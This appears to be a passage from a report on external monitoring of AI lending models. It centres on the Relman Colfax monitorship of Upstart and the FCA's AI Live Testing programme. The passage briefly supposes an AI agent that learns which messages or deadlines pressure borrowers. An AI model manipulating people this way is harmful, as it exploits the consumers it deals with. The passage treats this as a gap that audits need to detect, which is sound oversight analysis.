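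The fullest public example of outside monitoring concerns Upstart, a US lending platform. Under Upstart's agreement with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center, the law firm Relman Colfax examined Upstart's lending model and published four reports. In the final report, Relman Colfax (2024) found no quantitative evidence that the model's variables acted as close proxies for protected groups, but found lower approval rates for Black applicants. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) had acknowledged that such tests could not rule out proxies formed by combinations of variables.

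Under a rule fixed in advance, the monitor had to look for a less discriminatory model that would still meet Upstart's business needs whenever a gap in approval rates was both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. In its second report, Relman Colfax stressed that the gap did not by itself prove a breach of fair-lending law, because the comparison did not control for creditworthiness.

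Relman Colfax reports that Upstart updated its model before the monitor's analysis was complete. The monitor had identified what would probably have been a viable alternative model, but could then only recommend applying the same methods to the new version. An agent that retrains every month would be even more likely to change before testing is finished, so a monitor needs either a frozen copy to test or tests that run automatically on every version. In 2020 the CFPB had required Upstart to give notice of significant model changes before making them and to test the model periodically for accuracy and adverse effects by group.

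The monitorship also shows the limits of voluntary oversight. Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations but rejected the proposed alternative model, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). Part of the difficulty was judging whether two models perform equally well when nobody can predict exactly how either will perform in future. Relman Colfax had recommended allowing for that uncertainty in the comparison. A firm should agree with its monitor beforehand how large a loss of performance it will accept, because otherwise even a good audit may end in a dispute over a small difference.

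Upstart's model and the platform that Coots and colleagues studied predict credit risk. Neither audit tested an agent that learns which messages or deadlines persuade people, so the audits support the methods for comparing groups but provide little evidence of how well a firm would detect targeted pressure.

UK field tests may provide more relevant evidence. The FCA's AI Live Testing programme helps firms evaluate AI systems and work out how to monitor them in use. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first cohort. The second cohort began testing in April 2026, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.
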